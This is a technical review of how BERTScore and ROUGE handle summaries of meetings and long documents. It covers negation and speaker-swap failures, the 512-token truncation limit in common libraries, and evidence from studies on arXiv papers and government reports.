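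Researchers compute BERTScore with different models. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) uses rescaled scores from a large DeBERTa model with extra training on logical inference, while Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, needed a multilingual model for part of their work on European Parliament debates. Two BERTScores are comparable only if they use the same model, layer and rescaling, so a paper has to report all three. Different settings alone could produce the gap between city council and project meetings mentioned earlier.

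### What softer matching gains

Zhang and colleagues compare the reference "people like foreign cars" with two candidates, "people like visiting places abroad" and "consumers prefer imported cars". ROUGE-1 scores the first higher, 0.44 to 0.25, because it shares two words with the reference while the second shares only one. BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign" and "consumers" with "people".

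In the BERTScore paper, the test closest to summarization used shortened sentences and short paragraphs. BERTScore's recall correlated at 0.64 with ratings of how well the short version kept the meaning, compared with 0.58 for F1 and 0.51 for ROUGE-L. Precision correlated at only 0.36 with those ratings, but it had the highest correlation with grammar ratings, at 0.47. As with the image captions, recall seems to be the better guide to content.

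This should help with conversation, where correct summaries can differ widely in wording. It doesn't help when two summaries choose different content, for example when one reports Paul's question about the colour of the flowers and the other reports his decision to buy red roses.

### Names, negation and order

Suppose the candidate in the invented matrix is instead "Randolph will purchase earplugs", and that "Randolph" and "Maya" have a similarity of 0.75 because both are people's names and the subjects of similar sentences. If nothing else changes, F1 drops only from 0.85 to 0.80, although the wrong person now has the task. If the candidate is "Maya won't purchase earplugs" and the best match for "won't" is 0.50, F1 drops by less than 0.01. With a real model, changing a word also changes its neighbours' embeddings, so the drop would be different. In a 200-token summary, either error would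 affect an even smaller share of the average.

BERTScore's matching formula ignores word order. "Ola will call Kurt" and "Kurt will call Ola" contain the same tokens, so BERTScore can distinguish them only through the context encoded in the embeddings. Dialogue summaries swap speakers or put turns in the wrong order often enough that *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in such summaries, has a separate category for each.

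The embeddings do carry some of this information. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase pair scored higher than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore's F1 reached 0.69, much better than ROUGE-L's 0.54, but the false pair still scored higher nearly a third of the time. On ordinary question pairs, the two metrics were nearly level, at 0.76 for BERTScore and 0.74 for ROUGE-L.

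The original paper also lists translations with factual errors that BERTScore ranked much higher than human raters did. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations from most to least similar to their references, once by BERTScore and once by human rating. A translation that moved the closing of Hungary's border from Monday night to Tuesday ranked 135th by BERTScore and 413th by human rating. Another, which said that job seekers lacked English when the reference said German, ranked 131st and 558th. The reverse happened when "about 5ft 11in tall" in the reference became "about 1,80 metres in size", which ranked 551st by BERTScore and 124th by human rating.

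### Hanna and Bojar's tests

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, asked when the metric fails, which a correlation can't show. They set three conditions for it to meet. Two correct versions of a sentence should score close to 1 against each other, an incorrect version should score lower than a correct one, and a version with more errors should score lower than one with fewer.

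Their first dataset has German sentences that each pose a particular linguistic difficulty, with correct and incorrect English translations. BERTScore ranked the correct translation above every incorrect one in 75.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. Guessing would succeed about 38% of the time, as most examples had two incorrect translations. BERTScore's accuracy was 100% for ambiguous words but 42.9% for function words, the small grammatical words such as "or" and "not". In one example, the reference was "You're crazy, aren't you?", the correct translation was "You're crazy, right?" and an incorrect one was "You're crazy, or?". Some categories were very small, so their percentages are rough.

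The second dataset pairs each flawed machine translation with two correct ones: a translator's independent version and a corrected version of the machine's text. Hanna and Bojar used each correct version as the reference in turn and checked whether BERTScore rated the other correct version higher than the flawed one.

| Error in the machine translation | Independent reference | Reference made by correcting the machine's text |
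|---|---|---|
| Word order | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Wrong word | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Missing word | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Inflection | 100% | 50.0% |
| Untranslated word | 100% | 72.7% |

In the right-hand column, the flawed text is worded almost like the reference, and BERTScore does no better than chance on most error types. BLEU does far worse, with less than 13% in every category. If someone produces reference minutes by correcting an AI draft, the wording will also stay close to the draft's, which will give the system that wrote it an advantage despite its errors.

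The third dataset consists of essays by non-native speakers of English. Several people independently corrected each sentence. Hanna and Bojar left a chosen number of errors in one person's version and scored it against another's. The average was 0.841 with one error and 0.812 with five, so they concluded that BERTScore meets the third condition. But the average for the fully corrected versions of the same sentences also fell, from 0.850 to 0.821. The errors lowered the average by 0.009 in both cases, so this is weak evidence that the score tracks the number of errors.

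Similar phrasing affected the score much more. The sentences with five errors averaged 0.812 because they were edits of the same original, whereas pairs of correct but independent translations in the second dataset averaged 0.587. Hanna and Bojar suggest that BERTScore is better suited to comparing very different systems than similar ones.

### Newer tests of the same weakness

Cunningham and colleagues tested a speaker swap directly. In their made-up debate, John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money and Ringo would rather have pastries. They scored four summaries against the speeches, without a reference summary. They then had a language model extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, scored each extract against that speaker's own words, and averaged the scores.

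| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Ordinary BERTScore scores the reversed summary 0.10 higher than the correct paraphrase. Scoring by speaker puts them in the right order but depends on accurate extraction. Three annotators checked extracts for 30 speakers from real debates and judged 96% of the extracts accurate. The debate in the table is only three sentences long, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

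Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, report larger numbers for translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. They kept the candidate fixed and damaged the reference. Adding or removing a negation lowered BERTScore by 0.011 on average, and appending a neighbouring sentence lowered it by 0.023. Typos at the lightest of three levels, affecting 30% of the reference, lowered it by 0.068. A larger drop for typos is reasonable because they changed far more words, but the negation reversed the meaning and lowered the score only about a sixth as much. The score rose after a negation change in only 5% of cases, so BERTScore usually moves in the right direction, but very weakly.

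That ordering is unfortunate for summaries of speech, because a few names misspelled by the speech recogniser could lower the score more than a reversed decision. However, Kim and colleagues scrambled or deleted letters, while recognisers usually produce real words, so the effect on the score may differ.

They also report that swapping named entities, such as people and places, raised BERTScore in 95% of cases. This result is hard to accept because something other than the names probably changed. In their printed example, a sentence about battery life, almost the whole sentence is different, not just a name. A metric that counts shared characters also rose by 43 points on average, which a new name alone could hardly cause.

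Other recent tests mostly find weak or inconsistent reactions:

- *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) corrupted machine summaries of financial documents, for instance by dropping words. BERTScore preferred the intact version 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
- *Information Satisfaction* (2026) appended unrelated sentences, which should have lowered the score, but found no defined correlation for BERTScore. This is at odds with Kim and colleagues' result for an added sentence.
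- *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found that the effect of negation varied among Indian languages. BERTScore reacted markedly in Tamil and Telugu and much less in the others.

Part of the trouble with negation comes from the underlying models. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) cites earlier work which found that BERT often fills a gap in a sentence with the same word whether or not the sentence contains "not". Training can reduce the problem. Anschütz and colleagues trained a small version of BLEURT, a related metric, on tens of thousands of negated and paraphrased sentences. On deliberately damaged translations, the retrained version reacted to a negation more than half as strongly as to a completely unrelated translation, compared with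 under a fifth as strongly for the standard BLEURT. The researchers did not retrain BERTScore.

### Do models trained on writing misread speech?

Another explanation researchers often give for poor results on conversation is that the models behind these metrics learned from written text. That is true of the original BERT. *Disfluency Detection with Unlabeled Data and Small BERT Models* (2021) notes that its training text came from Wikipedia and books, whose style may not match the disorganised style of spontaneous speech. Whether this harms BERTScore is less clear. *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) found that metrics built on language models had mild correlations with errors in meeting summaries, "possibly due to" a gap between training data and meetings, but did not test that explanation.

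Kumar, Sundararaman and Vepa (2021), in *What BERT Based Language Models Learn in Spoken Transcripts*, tested how BERT-based models represent speech. They used call-centre transcripts in which the speech recogniser got about 18% of the words wrong. The models included BERT, RoBERTa and a version of RoBERTa trained further on transcripts. They froze each model, trained a simple classifier on its embeddings, and checked which features of the conversation the classifier could recover.

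The embeddings held a surprising amount of information about long pauses and overlapping speech, even though the models received only the words. They held little information about whether a speaker had finished a turn. They could show that a word was a recognition error, but not what kind. Further training on transcripts made wrongly substituted words easier to detect, but the embeddings lost much of their information about grammatical relations. Switching to a model trained on speech transcripts might therefore make BERTScore worse at distinguishing who did what to whom.

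Recognition errors hurt performance in at least one task. *Automatic Disfluency Detection from Untranscribed Speech* (2023) reports that a BERT model trained to find disfluencies did worse on automatic transcripts than on manual ones. But this study and Kumar and colleagues' both tested classifiers on transcripts. Neither measured whether the similarity of two embeddings reflects similarity of meaning, which BERTScore depends on.

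A simpler objection to the explanation is that BERTScore normally compares only the reference and the candidate, and both are usually written prose even when the source is speech. In QMSum, the collection of meetings that Kirstein and colleagues used, transcripts average about 9,070 words and reference summaries about 70. The summaries are much closer in style to Wikipedia than to a meeting. They can still contain specialist vocabulary and misheard names from the transcript, but they mostly leave out false starts and interruptions.

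The argument has more force when the model's input includes spoken language, as it does with extractive summaries, with Cunningham and colleagues' method of comparing extracts with the speeches, and with other metrics that take the transcript as input. Testing the argument for ordinary BERTScore would require scoring the same meeting summaries with two versions of one model, one of them further trained on conversation, and seeing which version's scores agree better with human ratings. None of these studies did this.

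## What a fixed context window cuts off

Unlike ROUGE, BERTScore relies on a language model that can process only a limited number of tokens at once. For BERT and RoBERTa, this context window is 512 tokens, or about 390 English words. A typical reference summary from a meeting dataset fits easily, but long minutes don't, and an average meeting transcript is more than twenty times the limit.

### Why the window is 512 tokens

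BERT processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, so it needs some way to represent their order. It does this by adding a position embedding, which is a list of numbers, to each token's own embedding. There is a different list for each position from 1 to 512. The model learned these lists from texts of at most 512 tokens and has none for later positions.

BERT's developers could have trained more positions, but this would have required much more computation. The model compares every token with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. Kirstein and colleagues list this computational demand among the main difficulties of summarising meetings. An average QMSum transcript has about 11,800 tokens, and processing it in one pass would take about 530 times as many comparisons as processing 512 tokens.

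The software adds a marker at the start and end of every text, which leaves 510 of the 512 positions for the text itself. Zhang and colleagues warn in the documentation for their bert_score program that BERTScore is "undefined" for longer texts with BERT, RoBERTa and similar models.

BERTScore runs the model on the candidate and the reference separately, so the limit applies to each one. A 450-token candidate and a 450-token reference both fit within the 512-token limit, even though they total 900 tokens.

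### What the software does with longer text

By default, bert_score uses RoBERTa-large for English. It keeps the first 510 tokens of a text and drops the rest. The latest version, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues' *bert-score 0.3.13* (2023), still includes a warning about this.

Users may never see that warning, because many run BERTScore through other software. Hugging Face's "evaluate" library, for example, passes both texts straight to bert_score and, in its 2020 design, has no setting for maximum length. It returns precision, recall, F1 and a code that identifies the model, layer, weighting and software versions. None of these shows whether the program dropped part of a text, so a paper that reports the code, as Zhang and colleagues ask, still doesn't reveal any truncation. The limitations section of Hugging Face's *Metric Card for BERT Score* covers unsupported languages and the size of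 the download, but not text length.

TorchMetrics, another Python library, behaves differently. Its documentation, Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, lists a maximum length of 512 tokens and a separate truncation setting, which is off by default. One entry indicates that the program trims longer texts regardless of this setting, but another indicates that it trims them only when the setting is on. If the program doesn't trim a long text, it will probably produce an error, because BERT has no embedding for position 513. The programmer AshwinAmbal got such an error when preparing a 632-token text for BERT in an unrelated task.

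With an error, the user at least learns that the text is too long. According to Lightning AI's *Changelog*, TorchMetrics gained its truncation setting in October 2024. The August 2024 release fixed a bug that misaligned candidates and references in the BERTScore calculation. Papers that use this library should therefore state its version as well as the model.

Other libraries may set a much lower limit. The documentation for the `aac_metrics.classes.bert_score_mrefs` module in aac-metrics, an audio-captioning package, gives a default maximum of 64 tokens. That is plenty for a one-sentence caption, but it is only about 48 words, which is shorter than the average QMSum reference.

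A third possibility is a crash unrelated to the length of the text. Before truncating, the software looks up the model's maximum length in the settings of its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The code of mbrs, a library that reuses parts of bert_score, includes this step. If a tokenizer has no maximum set, the software fills in a placeholder of about 10<sup>30</sup>. In *fix(bertscore): cap model_max_length to prevent Rust tokenizer OverflowError*, xodn348 (2026) traced a crash in Hugging Face's version to this placeholder, which is too large for the faster type of tokenizer to store. One of the models affected is the large DeBERTa model that Zhang and colleagues recommend over their own default.

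The fix proposed in May 2026 replaces the placeholder with 512 unless the user chooses another number. This would stop the crash, but it would also cut off the end of a long text without warning. Unlike BERT, DeBERTa has no fixed list of positions that runs out at 512. According to Hugging Face's documentation, it uses relative position embeddings, which represent how far apart two tokens are.

### When the limit matters

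English text has roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so 510 tokens is about 390 words. The table uses this ratio to show how much of texts of different lengths fits in three windows. The 1,024-token window belongs to BART, which some other metrics use, and the 8,192-token window to ModernBERT, a newer model. The meeting lengths are Kirstein and colleagues' averages for QMSum and its three parts, and the page lengths assume 500 words per single-spaced page.

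| Text | Words | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMSum reference summary | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One page | 500 | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Two pages | 1,000 | 39% | 79% | 100% |
| Four pages | 2,000 | 20% | 39% | 100% |
| Product design meeting (AMI) | 6,008 | 7% | 13% | 100% |
| Average QMSum meeting | 9,070 | 4% | 9% | 69% |
| Research meeting (ICSI) | 13,317 | 3% | 6% | 47% |
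| Parliamentary committee meeting | 13,762 | 3% | 6% | 46% |

A typical QMSum reference is far shorter than ordinary BERTScore's limit, with averages of 54 to 81 words across the dataset's three parts. Truncated references are therefore very unlikely to explain any poor agreement between BERTScore and people on these summaries. Candidate summaries can be longer, however. Kirstein and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and another language model summarise each meeting in chunks, and summaries assembled from many chunks can grow well beyond 70 words.

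Detailed minutes, full consultation notes and summaries of long reports often run to a page or more, so they can exceed the limit. Readers may need the end of such a text most, because minutes often close with a list of actions and a conventional consultation note ends with the assessment and treatment plan. If the note fills a page and a half, BERTScore compares the patient's history and perhaps the examination, but may miss the entire treatment plan.

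The figure of 1.3 tokens per word is a rule of thumb, and minutes full of unusual names may need more. Zhang and colleagues also note that RoBERTa's tokenizer creates extra tokens for consecutive spaces, which may occur in an indented list, and recommend removing the extra spaces before scoring.

Speaker labels in transcripts also use up tokens. An average QMSum meeting has 557 turns, so a three-token label on each turn would add about 1,700 tokens. Even without labels, the first 510 tokens cover only about 24 turns. At 150 words per minute, that is less than three minutes of talk, much of which may be greetings and the agenda.

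### How truncation changes the score

BERTScore gives 1.0 to two sets of minutes that share their first 510 tokens, even if one later records that the committee approved the budget and the other that it rejected the budget. The program truncates both texts before the model runs, so the inputs are identical and the model produces the same embeddings for both. Every token then has a match with a similarity of 1, which makes precision, recall and F1 all equal to 1. Rescaling against a baseline *b* doesn't change the score, because (1 − *b*)/(1 − *b*) is also 1.

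A quick way to test whether an implementation cuts off long texts is to change the last sentence of one and score the new version against the original. If the score is 1, apart from rounding, the program didn't read the end.

Truncation can also lower the score of a good summary. Suppose a reference spends 510 tokens on the budget and then 510 on staffing. Candidate A covers half of the points on each topic. Candidate B covers every point on the budget but never mentions staffing. Both candidates are accurate and 400 tokens long. For simplicity, assume that a token's best match scores 0.95 if the other text covers its content and 0.80 if not.

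| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, whole reference | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.91 |
| B, whole reference | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.91 |
| A, first 510 tokens of reference | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.88 |
| B, first 510 tokens of reference | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The two candidates tie when scored against the whole reference, but B scores clearly higher against the truncated one, even though it leaves out half the meeting. A loses precision because its sentences on staffing no longer have anything to match. A candidate that covers the right points in a different order can lose precision in the same way, for example if it puts the decisions first and the reference puts them last.

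When only the candidate is too long, truncation can hide padding. Language models often write more than the reference contains. If a model produces 800 words for a 70-word reference, BERTScore averages precision over roughly the first 390 words, so nothing after that point affects the score, whether it is correct, irrelevant or invented. A researcher who compares a concise system with a verbose one is then scoring all of the first system's summary but only about half of the second's.

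It is therefore worth counting the tokens in every candidate and reference before computing scores. A dataset whose references average 300 words may still contain many that exceed the limit.

### Metrics that read the transcript

The limit is a much bigger problem for source-based metrics, because the transcript is much longer than any summary of it. LENS, a trained metric built on RoBERTa, has the same 512-token window. Kirstein and colleagues therefore call it technically less suitable for judging meeting summaries when the transcript is part of the input.

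BARTScore, introduced in 2021, has a window of 1,024 tokens. It uses the language model BART to estimate how likely a candidate is, given another text. If the candidate *c* has *m* tokens and the other text is the source *s*, the score is

$$\text{BARTScore}(s \rightarrow c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(c_t \mid c_1,\ldots,c_{t-1}, s)$$

Here *p* is the probability that BART assigns to each token of the candidate, given the source and the candidate's earlier tokens. The idea is that a statement the source supports should be more probable than one it doesn't.

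BART's input holds only about the first 790 words of a transcript, or five minutes of talk. Suppose a committee postpones a vote 50 minutes into a meeting. The sentence "The committee postponed the vote" is true, but nothing in BART's input supports it, so it would score little higher than an invented sentence about the same committee. A summary of the opening remarks would have an unfair advantage. The score still looks normal, but it depends mostly on how well the summary fits the start of the meeting.

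BARTScore can also compare a candidate with a reference, and then 1,024 tokens is usually enough. BERTScore normally compares two summaries, but if it is used to compare a summary with a transcript, its window covers about 4% of an average QMSum meeting. Whether a metric can handle a long meeting therefore depends on which texts it compares, and papers should state this. Large language models used as judges mostly avoid the problem because their windows can fit a whole transcript.

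The metric's context window is separate from the summariser's. A summariser that reads only the first part of a meeting may produce a bad summary, which a good metric should score low. But if the metric also reads only the first part, it may score the summary high.

### Scoring in chunks

One way around the limit is to split a long text into pieces that fit. For BERTScore, the simplest method runs the model on each piece, joins the embeddings, and matches tokens across the whole texts as usual. This includes every token in the score and keeps the model, layer and matching formula the same.

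Splitting the text changes the embeddings near the cuts. If a piece begins with "She agreed to pay for it", the person's name and the thing she agreed to pay for may both be in the previous piece. Overlapping pieces reduce this problem. For example, a program can start a new 510-token piece every 255 tokens and take each token's embedding from the piece where the token is further from the nearest edge. Every token then has at least 127 tokens of context on each side, except near the start and end of the text. This roughly doubles the computation, but the total is still small for a few pages of minutes.

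Another method compares the candidate's first piece with the reference's first piece, the second with the second, and so on. It works only if both texts cover the same topics in the same order and at the same length. If the candidate spends an extra paragraph on the budget, every later piece is misaligned with the reference.

Source-based metrics need a different approach, because a summary sentence may correspond to any part of the meeting. An average QMSum transcript splits into 24 pieces. A program can score each summary sentence against every piece, but it then has to combine the 24 scores into one.

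Averaging the scores across all the pieces works badly because it hides a single strong match. Suppose a true sentence scores 0.95 against the piece that supports it and 0.80 against the other 23. Its average is 0.806, while a sentence that no piece supports gets 0.800. Taking the highest score preserves the difference, at 0.95 against 0.80, but can make the test too lenient. If someone proposes a new car park early in the meeting and the committee rejects the idea an hour later, the sentence "The committee will build a new car park" may still score high because it matches the early piece well, and the later piece that contradicts it can't lower the maximum.

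This is a particular weakness for conversation, where people often revise or withdraw what they said earlier.

### Selecting passages first

A program can search the transcript for the passages most relevant to a candidate sentence and give the metric only those, instead of scoring every piece. Passages from different parts of the meeting, such as the proposal for the car park and its rejection, could then fit in one window.

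The result then depends on the search as well as the metric. A true sentence gets a low score if the search misses its evidence, which can easily happen with conversation. In the pharmacy chat, a search based on shared words could easily return an earlier line that mentions earplugs instead of "i'll get you 5". Searching by embeddings may help, but a reply such as "sure, no prob" means little without the question before it. Retrieving several turns on either side of each match is safer.

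Selection also makes omissions harder to detect. If the candidate never mentions staffing, a search based on the candidate is unlikely to return the discussion of staffing. The metric can then show whether the candidate's statements have support, but not whether the candidate covers the meeting. Searching with the sentences of a human reference would retrieve the missing topics, but the metric would then need a reference again and would depend on what the reference's writer chose to include.

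Cunningham and colleagues also select text, because they score each extract against the words of a single speaker. This shortens the text, but the words of a chair who talks throughout a two-hour meeting could still run to many times 510 tokens.

### Extending the model's positions

Another option is to give BERT or RoBERTa more position embeddings. One method repeats the existing 512, so position 513 gets the same embedding as position 1, position 514 the same as position 2, and so on. Another method spreads them out and fills the gaps by interpolating between neighbors. To cover 2,048 positions, for example, it spaces the 512 embeddings four positions apart.

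Both methods let the model run on longer texts, but they change what the position embeddings mean. With copying, two tokens 512 places apart have the same position embedding. With stretching, neighbouring tokens have position embeddings much closer together than any in the model's training. The model needs further training on long texts to adapt, which also changes its other embeddings. A stretched RoBERTa is in effect a new model, so evidence about BERTScore with the original may not apply to it.

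Longformer extends RoBERTa's window to 4,096 tokens. Its position embeddings started as repeated copies of RoBERTa's, and the model was then trained further. To save computation, most of its tokens attend only to their neighbours. Zhang and colleagues' program supports Longformer, as well as BigBird and LED, which also limit which tokens the model compares. A window of 4,096 tokens holds about 3,150 words, enough for six pages of minutes but only about a third of an average QMSum meeting.

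### Models with longer windows

For long texts, Zhang and colleagues recommend XLNet, which uses relative positions and has no fixed maximum input length. However, a model that can process 5,000 tokens wasn't necessarily trained on texts that long, so its embeddings may be less reliable at that length.

*Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024) describes ModernBERT, a more recent option, as a direct replacement for BERT-like models. Its window of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,300 words, is more than enough for nearly any summary. The window also covers an average AMI meeting, but less than half of an average ICSI or parliamentary committee meeting.

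Anyone who replaces the model has to pick a layer and calculate a new baseline for rescaling, as Zhang and colleagues did for the old one. Their program includes scripts for both, though the layer script again relies on ratings of translations.

Even with a longer window, long texts still get more good matches by chance. If the similarities between unrelated tokens were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 20 would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on average, the highest of 500 about 3.0 and the highest of 8,000 about 3.8. Real similarities aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

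The Python package modern-bert-score offers BERTScore with ModernBERT. The package index PyPI (2026) dates version 0.0.2 to 23 March 2026. According to modern-bert-score's *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, the default model is ModernBERT-base. The scoring code doesn't set a window of its own, so the limit should be the model's 8,192 tokens unless another part of the package lowers it. Changing the last sentence of a long text, as described above, would test this. The package also offers RoBERTa, which has a 512-token window, so using the package doesn't guarantee that long texts are scored whole.

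In *Modern BERTScore for Fast Inference*, the developer LazerLambda promotes the package mainly for its speed and gives no correlations with human ratings. The package also provides shortened models, apparently cut at layer 17 for RoBERTa-large, the layer that Zhang and colleagues selected, and at layers 12 and 19 for the two ModernBERT models. But the default is the full ModernBERT-base. If the package takes its embeddings from the final layer, the scores may suffer, as Zhang and colleagues found with older models. Before relying on the package for long meeting minutes, a team should compare its scores, including those from the shortened models, with human ratings of a sample of those minutes.

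## What length alone does: evidence from long written documents

A meeting transcript is both long and spoken, so if a metric agrees poorly with human judgments of meeting summaries, either property could be the cause. Scientific papers and government reports can be about as long, but they are written and edited, so we can use them to study the effect of length without speech.

### Papers and government reports

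The main test comes from *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022), which used two collections. The arXiv papers average 6,446 tokens and their reference summaries 242. The GovReport documents, from the US Government Accountability Office, average 9,409 tokens and their reference summaries 607.

For each collection, Koh and colleagues built twelve summarisers from two language models, BART and PEGASUS, with input limits of 1,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Half of the summarisers received the beginning of the document, and the rest received sentences that a program picked from the whole document because they overlapped most with the reference. All twelve summarised the same 17 documents, which gave 204 summaries per collection.

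Three annotators, one with a background in accounting and two PhD students, rated every summary for relevance and factual consistency. Relevance was the share of the reference's main ideas that the summary contained. Factual consistency was the share of the summary's sentences without errors when checked against the source. The annotators' agreement on relevance, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.59, close to the 0.56 that Gao and Wan got for short chats.

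These are the Pearson correlations between the F1 scores and the ratings:

| Metric | Relevance, arXiv | Relevance, GovReport | Consistency, arXiv | Consistency, GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.14 | 0.43 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-1 agreed with the relevance ratings better than the other 13 metrics in the study did, on both collections. So length alone doesn't make ROUGE useless, although a correlation of 0.29 is weak. ROUGE-1's lead over BERTScore is also uncertain. The p-values suggest that Koh and colleagues calculated one correlation over all 204 summaries, which would give 0.29 a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.41. The real uncertainty is larger because the summaries come from only 17 documents.

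Koh and colleagues suggest that ROUGE did well because long-document collections tend to use formal language. There are few other ways to write "Medicare improper payments", so a good summary and its reference will share many words. They didn't test this explanation, and they warn that ROUGE may do worse when the references and machine summaries are more abstractive. Their data are consistent with that warning. GovReport's references copy longer passages from the source than arXiv's do, and ROUGE-1's correlation was higher on GovReport, although the two collections differ in many other ways.

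The design also favoured ROUGE. The annotators judged relevance by looking for the reference's ideas, much as the DUC judges did, so a summary that made different but equally important points would have scored lower on both relevance and ROUGE. Half of the summarisers worked from sentences chosen for their overlap with the reference, which a real summariser would not have. This selection should raise both their ROUGE scores and their relevance ratings, and so strengthen the correlation.

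BERTScore's developers left open which variant suits summaries, and the study offers some evidence. F1 had the highest Pearson correlation with relevance on both collections, at 0.22 and 0.38, compared with 0.16 and 0.34 for recall and 0.14 and 0.36 for precision. The differences are small, but they don't support the preference for recall that results on image captions suggested. For ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L on arXiv, however, recall did better than F1, at 0.23 and 0.22.

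### Did BERTScore read these summaries whole?

Koh and colleagues don't name the model behind their BERTScore or say how it handled long texts, even in the appendix, but the text lengths allow a good guess at how much it cut off. They capped the machine summaries at 512 tokens, so nearly all of each one would have fitted into the usual window. An average arXiv reference would have fitted easily, but an average GovReport reference, at 607 tokens, would have lost about its last 100 tokens, or 16%.

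Truncation may have lowered BERTScore's correlation, which trailed ROUGE-1's by 0.07 on arXiv and by 0.15 on GovReport, where truncation was likely. But BERTScore's correlation was much higher on GovReport than on arXiv, so losing the end of some references can't have lowered it much. Rescoring the GovReport summaries with a longer window would show how much truncation mattered.

### Factual errors

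Neither metric could identify the summaries with more factual errors. None of the eight consistency correlations in the table differs significantly from zero, even though 35% of the arXiv summaries and 81% of the GovReport summaries contained at least one factual error. Koh and colleagues also found that the summarisers given sentences with high overlap tended to write more relevant summaries but often made more factual mistakes. A team that picks its system by ROUGE could therefore end up with a less accurate one.

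Smaller collections give less consistent results. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (Wu, Iso and colleagues, 2023) compared the metrics with ratings of faithfulness (roughly, factual consistency) for 40 summaries of biomedical papers from PubMed and 40 summaries of stories from SQuALITY. ROUGE-1 had a Pearson correlation with the ratings of 0.32 on the papers and −0.33 on the stories, while BERTScore had 0.49 and −0.12. Stories are less formal than papers, so the lower correlations on stories fit Koh and colleagues' explanation, but 40 summaries of each kind are too few to show much.

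An earlier paper had reported a ROUGE-1 correlation of about 0.6 for the stories because it included the human-written reference summaries among the candidates. People rated these as faithful, and ROUGE naturally gave them very high scores. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the correlation fell to −0.33. ROUGE-1 scores separated the references from the machine summaries, but not the faithful machine summaries from the unfaithful ones.

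### What the start of a document leaves out

To find out how much a system misses when it reads only the start of a document, Koh and colleagues had annotators go through 700 arXiv papers and 100 government reports with their reference summaries. For each sentence in a reference, the annotators located the source paragraph that contained its idea. The share of these ideas that lay beyond the limit was similar in both collections:

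| Tokens read from the start | Ideas missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 80% |
| 4,000 | about 40% |
| 8,000 | about 20% |

The second thousand tokens contained more of the important content than the first thousand. By contrast, earlier research on news had found 60% of the most important sentences in the first third of the article.

A source-based metric with the table's 1,000-token window would miss the same evidence, and BERTScore's 512-token window would leave out at least as much.

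Summaries improved when the summarisers read more of the document. The relevance of BART's summaries, meaning how many of the main ideas they contained, rose by about 3 percentage points for every additional 1,000 tokens of input, or roughly 20 points between the 1,000-token and 8,000-token versions. ROUGE-1 rose by only 2.8 points on arXiv and 1.8 on GovReport. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a difference of 2 ROUGE points looks negligible, and here it accompanied a large difference in relevance.

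### How truncation affects a judge

Wu and colleagues measured how much truncating the source hurts the evaluator itself. They asked GPT-4 (June 2023 version) to rate Koh and colleagues' summaries from 1 to 5, and varied how much of the source it saw. In one condition, GPT-4 received the beginning of the document, up to a length limit. In another, a program picked the source sentences that shared the most words with the summary, up to the same limit, and kept them in their original order. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings of factual consistency.

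| Source tokens supplied | arXiv, beginning | arXiv, selected | GovReport, beginning | GovReport, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 512 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 1,024 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 2,048 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 4,096 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Whole document | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

("Whole document" includes some that Wu and colleagues had to shorten because the prompt could hold only about 8,000 tokens.)

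With the first 512 tokens of the document, GPT-4's agreement with people was a little over half of its agreement with the whole document. The evaluator and the summaries were the same in every row, so the difference directly measures the effect of truncation. With 512 selected tokens, agreement was at least as good as with the whole document, so the short window was less of a problem than filling it with the wrong part of the source.

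The effect of truncation also depends on how the document is organised. For arXiv papers, the first 2,048 tokens worked as well as the whole paper, probably because the introduction of a scientific paper states its main results. In government reports, the important passages are more spread out, and selection kept its advantage at every length. Meetings are probably more like the reports, because their decisions aren't known at the start.

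Selected passages worked best at around 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline beyond that length to a known weakness of language models at the time, which tended to overlook information in the middle of a long input. Newer models may not show the same decline. Results also varied between the models used as judges in 2023. GPT-3.5's consistency ratings for arXiv never correlated above about 0.2 with people's ratings, regardless of how much text it received or how the program selected that text.

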